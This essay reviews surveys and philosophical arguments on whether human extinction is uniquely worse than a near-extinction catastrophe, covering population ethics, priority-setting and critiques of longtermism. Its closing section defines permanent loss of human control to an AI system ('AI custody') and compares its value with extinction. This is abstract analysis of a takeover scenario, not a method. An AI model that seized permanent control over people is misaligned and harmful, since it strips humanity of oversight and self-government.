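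Two of these reasons have nothing to do with the victims, which is surprising because many people in the three-outcome experiments seemed to focus mainly on the deaths. The list itself may explain the difference, since an item about future generations reminds people of them, and a short reminder was enough to double the share of Britons who found extinction uniquely bad. People rated reasons they were shown, so we can't infer from the ratings which ones they would have thought of themselves.

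Suffering is only part of why people think extinction would be bad. Most participants in the 2024 survey had imagined a catastrophe involving a great deal of suffering. Participants thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average they still considered a painless one bad.

In the 2019 survey, people who expected a better future also tended to judge extinction to be worse. The correlation was fairly strong (0.51), which means that differences in expectations statistically account for about a quarter of the differences in the ratings (0.51² ≈ 0.26). This fits the idea that people who expect more from the future think more would be lost if humanity went extinct.

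General cheerfulness could explain some of this pattern, but probably not all of it. Optimism correlated at only 0.32 with how bad people judged extinction to be. If optimism were the only link between people's expectations and these judgments, the correlation between the two couldn't exceed 0.32, unless the survey's single question about optimism measured it poorly (which is quite possible). Fondness for humanity might also make someone both hopeful about its future and sad about its end.

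### Whether laypeople value new happy people

The loss of a good future makes extinction worse mainly in the view of people who think it is good for more happy people to come to exist. Many philosophers find it intuitive that adding happy people is neither good nor bad. Jan Narveson, for example, wrote that we favour "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people". If most laypeople agreed with him, they would place almost no value on the later future (F in the earlier algebra), apart from things like knowledge and culture.

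They don't seem to agree with him. When Schubert and colleagues asked whether a happy person coming into existence makes the world better, the average answer was 4.45 out of 7, only slightly toward "better". People who gave higher answers were somewhat more likely to find extinction bad (a correlation of 0.22).

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) found clearer support for valuing new lives. In the study, 157 Americans imagined a million people whose lives were exactly neutral, then one more who was as happy as anyone can be. On a scale where 4 meant no change, they rated the new world 5.06. When the added person was extremely unhappy instead, the rating was 3.08, so the two additions shifted ratings by about the same amount in opposite directions.

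In a second experiment, the happy person joined either an empty world or one with ten billion people. The average rating was 5.64 for the empty world and 4.74 for the full one. The empty world is more relevant to extinction, because extinction would leave nobody alive.

But people value additional lives less when the population is already large. In another experiment, participants compared pairs of civilizations that last for millions of years, with equally happy inhabitants and no problems of crowding or scarce resources. One civilization in each pair was ten times as large as the other. On a scale where 7 is a strong preference for the larger one, the average was 5.12 for 10,000 people against 1,000, and 4.33 for ten million against one million. For ten billion against one billion it was 3.71, a slight preference for the smaller civilization.

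These answers have mixed implications for the three-outcome question. Someone who thinks this way won't give much weight to the enormous number of people who could live in the future. But she also has less reason to share Alexandrie and Eden's worry that the population might stay small after a near-extinction catastrophe. If a billion happy people are at least as good as ten billion, the 1.6 billion survivors could preserve most of the future's value even if the population never returned to its old size, so r would be close to 1 for her.

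Suffering can also lower F. When Caviola and colleagues described lives of extreme happiness and extreme misery, participants on average said about 75% of people had to be happy for it to be better that the world exists than not. Someone with that standard who expects a third of future people to be miserable should judge the future worse than nothing. When the happiness and unhappiness were mild, and participants accepted that they were equally intense, the requirement fell to about 62%, and the most common answer was 51%.

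The required share seems to depend heavily on the wording. *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, reports a version in which people decided whether to push a button that creates a new world. On average, they wanted about 100 happy people for each unhappy one. Creating a world may feel like taking responsibility for everyone who suffers in it, which people don't bear for a future that arrives by itself.

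Reinstein, who summarized two expert evaluations of *Population ethical intuitions* for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, called the paper a strong start but wanted follow-up work before drawing confident conclusions. That seems right, because the experiments are good evidence that most laypeople aren't neutral about new happy lives, but they don't reliably measure how much laypeople value those lives.

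### Bad, uniquely bad and top priority

A person can think extinction is bad without thinking it is uniquely bad. Whether preventing it should be society's top priority also depends on how likely extinction is, how much anyone can do about it and what other problems need the same money and effort.

Suppose someone counts only the deaths of people now alive, and therefore doesn't find extinction uniquely bad. If she thinks it has a 5% chance of happening this century, the expected number of deaths is 5% of 8 billion, or 400 million. That could easily be enough for her to make prevention the top priority, without the longtermist argument about future generations. Someone else might agree with Parfit that extinction is uniquely bad and still give prevention a low priority, because she thinks extinction before 2100 is practically impossible.

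So we can't infer how many people would put preventing extinction first from the share who find it uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suggest that the majority's view could partly explain why societies invest so little in reducing existential risk. Testing this would require asking the same members of the public whether extinction is uniquely bad and what priority they give to preventing it, and no published survey appears to have done that. Coleman and colleagues asked about priority but left out near-extinction catastrophes.

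Oregon Research Institute's *The End of the World* describes a project that will survey the public about extinction and the global catastrophes that might lead to it, including how much action people want on each. The answers would be useful, especially if the researchers also ask which of Parfit's two differences is greater.

### Priority depends on the question

Existing surveys measure priority in several ways, and the results don't agree:

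| Question | Participants | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Should reducing extinction risk be "the very highest priority"? (Coleman and colleagues) | 185 Americans | 62.7% agreed |
| Is funding this work more important than funding areas such as education, health care and social security? (Schubert and colleagues) | 183 Americans | Leaned towards extinction (5.43, midpoint 4) |
| Rank eight issues by importance (Coleman and colleagues) | 251 Americans | Extinction came sixth |
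| Divide limited resources between extinction risk and each of five current issues, from −3 to +3 (Coleman and colleagues, January 2023) | Control group, about 500 Americans | Leaned towards extinction (+0.54) |
| The same choice (Coleman and colleagues, March 2023) | Control group, about 280 Americans | Leaned towards the current issues (−0.68) |

Agreeing with a single statement is easy, and survey participants tend to agree with whatever they read. The 185 Americans in the first row also thought the world should spend 11% of its income on reducing extinction risk (the median answer), compared with the 2% they believed it spends now. That is a huge amount, and they didn't have to say what should be cut to pay for it.

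When respondents had to rank issues against each other, they put healthcare first, followed by poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Reducing extinction risk came sixth, ahead of only transportation and car crashes. The difference between its average rank of 5.32 and the 5.05 for law and order could be due to chance.

Participants varied widely around that average. The standard deviation of the ranks was 2.73 for extinction, compared with 1.55 for healthcare. An even spread of answers from first place to eighth would have given only 2.29, so many participants must have put extinction at or near the top and many others at or near the bottom. Coleman and colleagues conclude that people see preventing extinction as one of several important priorities, which fits the average but probably not most individuals.

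People may also rank preventing extinction lower when it competes with familiar problems, for reasons unrelated to the value of humanity's survival. They might feel a stronger duty to help those who are already suffering. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study this preference rigorously, although it could explain much of the result.

The last two rows are the hardest to reconcile. Both studies recruited Americans from the same website, two months apart, and asked them to compare extinction risk with the same five issues: healthcare, education, law and order, transportation and homelessness. Yet the averages differ by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. Participants in January had just read about a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened, whereas those in March had just estimated how likely extinction is. Perhaps the first task drew attention to the size of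 the disaster and the second to its improbability. Changing the sign of one average would also make the results almost the same, so someone may have reversed the scale in one of the studies. The data are public, so another researcher could check.

### How likely extinction would have to be

People's estimates of the probability of extinction are fairly high, so they don't seem to rank it low because they think it's very unlikely. The median American estimate was 5% in both 2022 and 2024. In China it was 15%, though the difference between the countries could be due to chance. About three-quarters of each sample put the probability at 1% or more.

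Coleman and colleagues note that in an earlier study only 3.1% of participants expected extinction within 100 years. The two findings are compatible, because someone who thinks humanity will probably last for thousands of years can still think there is a 5% chance that it won't survive this century.

Coleman and colleagues then asked how likely extinction would have to be this century for preventing it to be the very highest priority of governments and society. The median answer, which they call the *required likelihood*, was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. For 71.4% of American participants and 64.3% of Chinese participants, the required likelihood was above their own estimate of the chance of extinction, so by their own standards extinction wasn't likely enough to be the highest priority.

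The 71.4% come from the same group of 185 Americans, 62.7% of whom had agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority. So at least 63 participants (34%) must have agreed with that statement but given numbers that implied it should not be the highest priority. Some may have agreed without thinking much, and others may have picked a high percentage because it sounded right for an emergency. In either case, 30% may not be a threshold that people actually use.

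In the same sample, 92.4% said that humanity could take actions to reduce the risk at least slightly, so most people don't seem to think prevention is hopeless. But Coleman and colleagues point out that a person could agree with that statement and still doubt that anyone knows which actions would work, or think that the reduction would be too small to justify the cost.

### Asking about a city first

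A required likelihood of 30% looks strange under expected value theory. According to this theory, people should multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results and choose the action with the highest total. A 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is worth 100 lives on average, so it beats saving one person for certain.

Now suppose that only deaths matter and that every risk is equally easy to reduce. Let B be the number of expected deaths from society's most serious other problem. A risk to N people becomes the top priority once its probability p makes pN greater than B, so the threshold is p = B/N. For a city of one million and a world of eight billion, this gives

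- city threshold = B / 1,000,000
- world threshold = B / 8,000,000,000

The world threshold is therefore 1/8,000 of the city threshold. Someone who would make the city the top priority at a probability of 80% should make the world the top priority at 0.01%. Even someone who required certainty for the city would have a threshold of only 0.0125% for the world. Giving any value to future generations would lower the world threshold further.

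In January 2023, Coleman and colleagues tested whether this comparison changes people's minds by randomly assigning 1,000 Americans to two groups. One group first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the highest priority, then answered the question about the whole world. The other group answered only the question about the world.

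The city question lowered the median required likelihood for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. People evidently noticed that extinction is a much bigger disaster, but they didn't come close to lowering the required likelihood in proportion to the number of deaths. If they had, even a required likelihood of 100% for the city would have implied 0.0125% for extinction, and the new median is 760 times that.

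That doesn't make 9.5% an absurd answer. A 9.5% risk to eight billion people means 760 million expected deaths. A disease that killed ten million people a year from 2023 to the end of the century would cause about 770 million, so someone with such a problem in mind could reasonably choose a threshold near 9.5%. By the same reasoning, even the certain death of a million people wouldn't come first for her, but the survey only accepted answers from 0% to 100%, so she couldn't have said so. A threshold of 30% is harder to defend this way, because the rival problem would have to kill about 31 million people a year, roughly half of all deaths today.

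After these questions, both groups chose between extinction risk and the five current issues. The average was +0.54 in the control group and +0.64 in the group that had considered the city first. This small difference could easily be due to chance. Coleman and colleagues take the result as some evidence that people don't set their priorities by comparing how likely extinction is with how likely it would need to be to take priority.

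The experiment can't show whether people follow or ignore their own thresholds, because the city question moved few people past them. The share whose required likelihood was above their estimate fell from 75.1% to 62.7%, or about 12 percentage points. If that 12% had each raised the priority they gave to preventing extinction by a full point, the group's average would have risen by only 0.12. The observed rise was 0.10, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.1 to a rise of about 0.3.

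### Training in expected value

The training experiment from the previous section took place in March 2023, with 568 Americans. The trained group learned expected value reasoning, which means multiplying the probability of a disaster by its size. In one example, a volcanic eruption was unlikely but could kill thousands of people, so paying for protection was justified. Most participants understood the lesson, since 85.4% solved at least two of the three practice problems. The researchers then told them to apply this reasoning to the questions about extinction.

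The median likelihood of extinction required for preventing it to come first was 20% in the trained group and 22% in the control group, and the priority scores were −0.69 and −0.68. The training unexpectedly lowered people's median estimate of how likely extinction is, from 12% to 5%. As a result, the share who thought extinction wasn't likely enough to come first rose from 60.9% to 77.0%.

The exercises may have made people more careful with probabilities, or an example about an unlikely disaster may have encouraged them to write down smaller numbers. The training also didn't cover what the future is worth, so a participant who values extinction prevention no more than other good causes could do the multiplication correctly and keep the same priorities.

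*Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, described people's judgments about priority as "relatively fixed and hard to change by reason-based interventions". A brief comparison and a brief lesson did have little effect in the two experiments. But unless someone reversed a scale, the control groups differed from each other by more than a point, far more than the effect of either intervention. People may be hard to persuade with an argument about probabilities but still be easily influenced by what they have just read.

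### Messages about AI

Campaigners also want to know what would move people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI risks on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set, thinking of actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

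Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk had the lowest average score and ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups. They did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, ranking fourth.

The method only ranks the messages against each other, so a message in last place could still persuade many people. Three messages are a small sample of possible messages about existential risk. A single badly received message pulled down the average for mental health, which shows how much the ranking can depend on wording. Participants said what would move them to act, but nobody observed whether they acted.

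Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to demand regulation of AI, and they argue that campaigns should start with harms people already know. One reason they give is that people avoid reminders of their own death, though they admit they have no direct experimental evidence of this with AI. Their own results make it doubtful, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet they did better than messages about existential risk.

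Participants more plausibly passed over the message about extinction because it seemed remote or hard to believe. People can easily imagine losing a job, but many may doubt that AI could kill everyone. Someone with that doubt could still think extinction would be terrible, so the test isn't evidence that Americans don't care whether humanity survives.

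## Where philosophers and existential-risk workers part from the public

For Study 3, Schubert and colleagues put the three-outcome question to people focused on existential risk. They recruited 196 people through the Effective Altruism Newsletter and social media groups devoted to reducing existential risk. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.) They kept the 83 who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, then dropped 12 who failed an attention check. The remaining 71, whom they call existential-risk mitigators, had an average age of 30.5, and 14% were women.

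| Sample | Control version | Utopia version | Mitigators' lead, control | Mitigators' lead, utopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential-risk mitigators | 85.7% (24 of 28) | 94.6% (35 of 37) | – | – |
| Oxford students | 36.9% | 76.8% | 49 points | 18 points |
| British public | 23.5% | 76.7% | 62 points | 18 points |
| American public | 18.8% | 66.9% | 67 points | 28 points |

As before, these are the shares who found extinction uniquely bad among those who gave the expected ranking. The control group had only 28 mitigators, so the 95% confidence interval for their share is wide, from about 69% to 94%, but even the lower end is far above the shares in the other samples. Counting the three mitigators who gave an unexpected ranking as denying that extinction is uniquely bad lowers the mitigators' share only to 77%.

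The shortage of women doesn't explain the gap either. Even if every Briton who found extinction uniquely bad were a man, and the control group had the same mix of men and women as the whole sample, only about 36% of British men would have held that view. The same calculation for the Americans gives nearly the same figure.

The promise of a utopia had no clear effect on the mitigators' answers, since chance could easily produce a 9-point rise in groups this small. It also could have changed few answers, because only 4 of the 28 mitigators in the control group chose the first difference. Most mitigators apparently supplied the assumptions themselves. By the earlier algebra, the second difference can be greater only if more than half of the future's value survives the near-extinction catastrophe, so most of them must have assumed that recovery was likely, even though nothing they read suggested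 it.

Mitigators were 62 points more likely than the British public to judge extinction uniquely bad, but the gap fell to 18 points when both groups read the same description of a wonderful future with a guaranteed recovery. Much of the disagreement seems to come from what people assume, or fail to consider, when nobody describes the future to them. The two groups may still have different values, because a very long utopia is worth so much that even someone who gives each future life a hundredth of the usual weight could judge its loss worse than the deaths.

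### What the link can't show

Schubert and colleagues suggest that finding extinction uniquely bad "may be a key motivator" for devoting oneself to preventing it. They also take the result as support for their question, since it connects people's answers with what they do. The connection is real, but the behaviour is fairly modest. These people had subscribed to a newsletter or joined a group, and they named existential risk as their top cause. The article doesn't report how many worked on the problem or gave money to it.

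Joining such a group could also influence the judgment. Someone who joined out of fear of a pandemic would probably soon come across Parfit's comparison, one of the best-known arguments in that community, so many of the 71 may have recognized the question. The control version did not remind readers about the future, but they had probably seen many such reminders before. A taste for abstract argument could also lead people to both the cause and the judgment.

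Who joins also depends on other beliefs. *The Long-Term Future*, a page on the movement's website, recommends the cause particularly to readers who expect serious existential threats in the next century and are comfortable with uncertainty about their impact. A person can meet both conditions without having a view on Parfit's two differences. Four of the 28 mitigators chose the first difference, and the expected deaths of people now alive would be reason enough for them to care about extinction.

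The 113 recruits who didn't name existential risk as their top cause would have made the best comparison group, because they came through the same channels and had presumably met many of the same arguments. If they found extinction uniquely bad just as often as those who did name it, the judgment would look more like a common opinion in the movement than a reason for choosing existential risk. Asking newcomers the question before they have read much, and then seeing which cause they choose a year or two later, would be an even better test.

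The result also doesn't show what experts think. Schubert and colleagues selected people committed to reducing existential risk, and judging extinction uniquely bad is a reason to make that commitment. This is like polling vegetarians on whether animal suffering matters. Some mitigators may know a lot about pandemics or how societies recover from disasters, which could make their estimate of r, the share of the future that survives a near-extinction catastrophe, better than other people's. But that knowledge wouldn't give them special authority on how much unborn people count.

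The mitigators also answered three questions that compare painless extinction with a catastrophe that kills half of humanity and allows a full recovery. They said which they would rather prevent, which of two political parties they would support and what government leaders ought to do. Their answers are limited evidence of concern about the future. If "painless extinction" means that everyone dies painlessly, it still kills twice as many people, so someone who only counts deaths would also choose to prevent it.

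### Three views of a world without people

Philosophers disagree among themselves about whether anything is bad about extinction apart from the dying. Let D be the badness of the process by which humanity dies out, including the pain, the fear and the lives cut short. Let X be whatever is bad about there being no humans afterwards. The badness of extinction is then D + X, and the main positions differ over X:

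- On *further-loss views*, X is positive and usually enormous.
- On *equivalence views*, X is zero. Extinction is exactly as bad as the dying it involves.
- On *pro-extinctionist views*, X is negative, because a world without people is better than one in which they carry on.

These views differ when nobody dies early. Suppose everyone freely decides not to have children and the last people die contentedly in old age, so D is close to zero. An equivalence theorist sees nothing terrible in this, and a pro-extinctionist welcomes it. Sidgwick, a further-loss theorist, condemned even this peaceful ending as harshly as the destruction of mankind that Parfit had in mind.

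Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, gives one of the fullest defences of a further-loss view. Humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years, he argues, which makes the expected value of the future astronomically great. Some of our actions can be expected to change how that future goes in "not-ridiculously-small ways". He concludes that what matters most, in expectation, is doing what is best for the path our descendants take. The argument relies on four assumptions about value:

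- *Period Independence*: how well history goes as a whole depends on how well each period goes.
- *Additionality*: a period in which people live good lives makes history better than a period with nobody in it.
- *Temporal Impartiality*: the value of a period doesn't depend on when it happens.
- *Risk Neutrality*: an even chance of some benefit is worth half as much as the benefit itself.

An equivalence theorist can block the argument by rejecting Additionality. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, an outline of the same project, Beckstead acknowledges that if conditions of this kind are significantly relaxed, the far future matters much less and causes such as world health become more pressing. He also counts any valuable successors as part of humanity, so much of the loss he has in mind wouldn't occur if the last humans died but such successors carried on.

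Among other further-loss theorists, Bostrom emphasizes the lives that could still be lived, at least 10¹⁶ by an estimate he calls conservative. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) describes the loss as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential and adds that humans may be the only beings in the universe who can act on moral reasons. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill separate a claim about which outcomes are better from a claim about what people ought to do, and defend both without assuming that only consequences matter. They believe a society that accepted their view would change many of its priorities.

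The further loss could be something other than future happiness. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic study of extinction risk and impatience, includes human history and heritage among the things that would disappear. It also discusses the consolation that something of a person lives on through her descendants, which extinction would take from everyone at once. Someone who cares only about people now alive could count this as a loss to them, and so see the deaths of the last fifth of humanity as different from the other deaths.

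Among equivalence theorists, Narveson sees no duty to keep humanity going for the sake of people who would otherwise never exist. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) cites another philosopher, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction is wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, not because it prevents billions of people from being born. She works in the contractualist tradition, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle nobody could reasonably reject, and people who never exist can't reject anything.

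An equivalence theorist can still think extinction would be horrifying. More than eight billion people would die, and if they knew what was coming, they would also despair at the end of everything they had worked for. That despair is part of D, and in principle it could be large enough to make the second difference greater. But it can't have that effect in the three-outcome question, because the catastrophe kills people "immediately", before they could learn that they are the last.

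David Benatar is the best-known living pro-extinctionist. He argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Others favor extinction because of how much people suffer or how much harm humans do to the rest of nature. Most pro-extinctionists, including Benatar, reject killing as a means to extinction and want people to stop having children instead. So a pro-extinctionist who thinks D outweighs the benefit of an empty world may well rank a catastrophe that kills everyone as the worst of the three outcomes.

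A popular intuition, which Mogensen describes in *What does the future ask of us?*, partly supports this position. It holds that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse, while adding a person with a miserable life makes it worse. If that is right, happy future people add nothing to F, the value of the later future, and miserable ones reduce it, so F can never be positive. Someone who holds this view can still care a great deal about the far future, since there may be misery to prevent, but she needs another reason to regret humanity's absence from it.

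Philosophers are therefore divided among themselves, and it would be misleading to say that they disagree with the public as a group. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results. We can't infer from that figure how many philosophers would find extinction uniquely bad, because consequentialists can be pro-extinctionists, and Parfit expected many non-utilitarians to agree with him.

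### Where the disagreement comes from

A layperson who denies that extinction is uniquely bad might disagree with Parfit about how much future people count, how many there will be, how well they will live, or whether humanity would recover. These are the quantities from the earlier algebra, and some are more promising explanations of the disagreement than others.

The number of future people is the least promising explanation for the disagreement. According to *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), recent defences of longtermism all appeal to the astronomical scale of the future, and the most plausible source of that scale is the number of individuals who might live. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) estimates that ten billion people at a time, living a hundred years each, would add up to 10¹⁷ lives over a billion years, ten million times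 as many as are alive now. Some longtermists include simulated people and get as far as 10⁵⁸. But someone who counts future lives fully and expects humanity to recover from a near-extinction needs only a few decades of those lives to agree with Parfit. She can reject the simulations and most of the billion years.

How well those people will live could matter more, because it can change the sign of F. But the average forecasts in the surveys weren't nearly pessimistic enough to do so.

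The weight of future people is more complicated because it involves two questions. The first is whether people matter less for being born later. Wilkinson's *How to neglect the long term* argues that they don't, since being born in 2960 rather than 1960 makes no difference to the moral value of someone's well-being. It points out that this already raises the stakes enormously, even without assuming that it is good to make more people exist. The second question is whether it is good that future people exist at all, and this is the one that matters for extinction. Someone could accept Wilkinson's argument and work hard to leave a clean planet for future generations, yet see no loss if those generations never existed.

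*Eigenism (2026)* takes the opposite view on whether a person's date of birth matters morally. It ties moral concern to how closely others are connected to us, which gives us a strong duty to our children and grandchildren and a much weaker one to strangers in the deep future. It rejects treating the flourishing of people alive today as a mere "tie-breaker".

At first sight, a preference for near generations isn't enough to produce the majority's answer. Suppose the remaining lives of people alive now are worth L, and each later generation's lives are also worth L before discounting. If each generation counts half as much as the one before, all later generations together are worth L/2 + L/4 + L/8 + ... = L, which is more than the 0.75L needed when r is 0.9.

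But r would not be 0.9 for this person. The generations she cares about most are the ones that would have to live through the recovery. Suppose that after the death of 80%, the next generation has 20% of its normal numbers, the one after that has 40%, the third has 80%, and all later ones are back to normal:

| Generation | Share of the future's value | Share that survives the catastrophe | Contribution to r |
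|---|---|---|---|
| Next | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0.125 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| All later | 0.125 | 1 | 0.125 |

The last column sums to r = 0.425, which is below one half, so the first difference is greater, by 1.375 to 0.625. She can therefore consistently deny that extinction is uniquely bad, even though she values future people and expects humanity to recover completely within about a century. For someone who gives all generations equal weight, that century of recovery would hardly matter, and r would be close to 1.

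Cremer and Kemp consider it one of history's great unanswered questions whether a single global catastrophe could permanently change humanity's course. They criticize existential-risk researchers for drawing a sharp line between catastrophes that would and those that wouldn't, because nobody understands societies well enough to say where the line falls. If they are right, confidence in recovery (an r close to 1) is hard to justify, and even people who share all of Parfit's values have reason to doubt his "very much greater".

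### Is the lay answer a mistake?

Many people seem to leave out something they would care about if they thought of it, and this is the best evidence of a mistake. Schubert and colleagues infer this mainly from the effect of the reminder, but they also see a hint of it in the link with cognitive reflection.

Beckstead offers a more general reason for distrusting the unprompted answers. He compares moral philosophy to drawing a curve through a set of measurements. When the measuring instrument is unreliable, a scientist should let the curve miss some of the points and rely more on her prior expectations, such as a preference for simple curves. Beckstead thinks our intuitions about particular cases are similarly unreliable, given the many biases psychologists have documented and the moral errors of earlier societies. He would therefore give simple principles more weight, especially on the far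 future, where he sees additional reasons to distrust intuition.

The argument doesn't clearly favour longtermists, though. Beckstead accepts that philosophers probably have moral biases too, and that it is hard to know how to correct for errors that all lean the same way. His simple principles also lead to a conclusion he can't fully accept, which he calls *fanaticism*. It says that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however tiny, is better than any chance of a finite good. He argues that rejecting fanaticism means giving up other principles that seem very obvious, admits he has no solution, and recommends using the inconsistent principles "tastefully". But taste is a kind of intuition, and if philosophers may use it to overrule simple principles that lead to fanaticism, a layperson can fairly ask why it may not also be used when those principles imply that billions of deaths matter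 less than the absence of people who were never born.

The reminder experiment also gives a rough idea of how much of the public's judgment comes from neglecting the future. In Britain, 77% of people chose the first difference without a reminder, compared with 50% after reading one. So the reminder changed the answers of about a third of the British majority, and about a quarter of the American one. Some of these people may have followed a hint about what the experimenters thought important, and a longer or better reminder might have persuaded more. But most of the majority apparently stood by their answer after the text had drawn their attention to the future, so calling them careless doesn't refute their view.

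The public's position has much in its favour. The victims of a catastrophe are real people with plans and families, and many moral theories give them a claim that merely possible people don't have. It is also reasonable to doubt very optimistic forecasts. A person told in an experiment that the future will be free of war, crime and sadness may answer as if that were true, but still discount it in real life because nobody has given her evidence that it is likely.

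Agreement among longtermists is weak evidence against her, because they chose their field. A philosopher who becomes convinced that the far future matters enormously has a strong reason to spend a career writing about it, whereas one who finds equivalence views obvious can say so in an article and return to other work. The literature on extinction will therefore contain more further-loss arguments than the opinions of philosophers in general would suggest. Those arguments may still be good, but their number is a poor guide to how many philosophers have considered the question and been persuaded.

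So the lay answer seems to be an oversight for some people and a defensible moral view for others. The 77% who gave that answer to the control version of the question include both groups.

### Whose values should count

Cremer and Kemp argue that the study of existential risk depends too heavily on the values of a small group. They call the dominant outlook the *techno-utopian approach*, and describe it as a combination of three positions:

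- total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest sum of well-being
- transhumanism, which values exploring forms of life beyond the human
- strong longtermism, on which effects on the far future often matter most

They think each is uncommon and the combination is rarer. They cite as evidence the figure for consequentialist philosophers and a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of whom were men, with a median age in the early thirties. The mitigators in Study 3 were similar. Their average age was 30.5, and 86% were not women.

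Cremer and Kemp give an example of how such values can affect the definition of a risk. On Bostrom's early account, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches technological maturity. A billion years of sustainable and equal human life without major technological progress would belong in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone. Cremer and Kemp suspect few people would see those outcomes as morally equivalent.

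They concede that an unusual view can still be true. They worry that it is dangerous to rely on one minority outlook when nobody knows which moral theory is correct. They expect the reply that these people are only scholars, free to explore ideas, and answer that the scholars' influence is growing. A report by the UN Secretary-General refers to existential risks, Boris Johnson cited Ord while he was prime minister, and a think tank has given the British government advice from prominent existential-risk researchers. The longtermist philosophers Barrett and Schmidt (2022) argue in *Longtermist political philosophy* that the case for longtermism is more robust for institutions than for individuals, and that people who build or shape institutions should make the long-term future a key priority.

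Longtermists can reply that their case doesn't depend on the techno-utopian package. Greaves and MacAskill say that strong longtermism follows from a much broader set of views than people have assumed. But Cremer and Kemp think the non-utilitarian arguments explain why extinction should matter on many moral theories, not why most of the value at stake should lie in the far future.

This reply works better for extinction than for the wider category of existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would agree extinction should be avoided, and they expect disagreement mainly about which futures are worth protecting. The evidence on extinction supports them. Schubert and colleagues and Coleman and colleagues asked four samples directly whether extinction would be bad, and between 66% and 78% of each sample said yes. The charge of unrepresentativeness applies to the size of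 the further loss, and to the sacrifices that longtermists might ask of everyone else because of it.

A harder problem for Cremer and Kemp is that it is unclear which public views a representative field should reflect. The share of Britons who found extinction uniquely bad ranged from under a quarter to over three-quarters, depending on what they read about the future. Cremer and Kemp recognize that survey answers depend heavily on framing, and they propose public deliberation in addition to surveys. That would be an improvement, but the organizers would still have to decide how to describe the future to participants, and the experiments suggest that this choice could determine the result.

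Kent had raised the same question about authority two decades earlier, when some people feared that RHIC, a particle collider in the United States, might create a hypothetical form of matter that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists calculated that the chance of this over ten years was less than 2 in 100 million and called the experiment safe. Kent pointed out that a risk at that upper bound would mean 120 expected deaths in a world of six billion, and that nobody would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. He stressed that the true risk may well have been zero. Including his 10¹⁷ future lives raises the expected loss at the same bound to two billion lives.

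He then asked whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone. His own view was that our successors' lives are worth as much as our contemporaries', but he thought the question hadn't been debated widely enough for anyone to know what most people believed. He wrote that policy on such risks should follow the majority view, and that people on either side should remember that the majority might disagree with them.

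One objection is that the majority of people now alive is a small minority of everyone the decision affects. This begs the question, because it counts people who will exist only if humanity survives, and the two sides dispute whether those people count. Kent finds some support for his view in British radiation policy, which gives people living at any future time at least as much protection as people living today. But an equivalence theorist can fully accept that rule, because it protects people who are going to exist.

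The public may not have a settled view to follow, which is a bigger problem for Kent's principle. A government bound by the unprompted answers would have adopted a judgment that reading a single paragraph could reduce to an even split.

Even on the majority view, the risks Kent had in mind would require great caution. British radiation rules didn't allow a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. Kent applied the same standard to the whole world population and, giving no value to future generations, got a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year for a catastrophe that kills everyone. Including future lives would lower it to 10⁻²². The physicists' bound of 2 in 100 million over ten years, converted to a yearly risk, is about two million times even the more lenient limit.

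## How people rank permanent subjection against death

As of October 2026, no representative survey appears to have asked people whether they would rather humanity died out or lived on forever under the control of an AI system. The experiments on the three-outcome question left such futures out. Schubert told his audience that he would talk only about extinction, not about existential catastrophes that people survive. Readers can therefore only infer the public's view from answers to other questions, mostly about communism, illness and imagined futures.

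### What a direct test would need

*Permanent loss of control*, also called disempowerment, means that humans survive but can never again decide their collective future. If an AI system keeps them alive in that condition, they are in *AI custody*. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts control as permanently lost only if people have lost the practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI, and will never have a realistic way to get it back. Depending on AI isn't enough, and neither is a century without control if people later regain it.

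By that standard, the survivors could still be numerous and prosperous. AI custody therefore covers comfortable lives as well as lives in cages, so survey designers would have to describe the living conditions and what happens to later generations. They would also have to state that control is permanent, because respondents will otherwise hope for an escape.

The earlier algebra shows why later generations matter so much. As before, L is the value of the remaining lives of people alive now and F is the value of the later future, here assuming people stay free. Suppose AI custody preserves a share a of L and a share b of F. Either share can be negative, if custody makes lives worse than nothing. The value each outcome leaves in place is then

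- AI custody: aL + bF
- everyone dies: 0

With L = 1 and F = 10, a few cases look like this:

| What custody is like | a | b | Value of custody | Better than extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable for everyone | 0.8 | 0.8 | 8.8 | yes |
| Miserable for those who remember freedom, tolerable for those born later | −0.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 | yes |
| Tolerable now, miserable later | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.7 | no |
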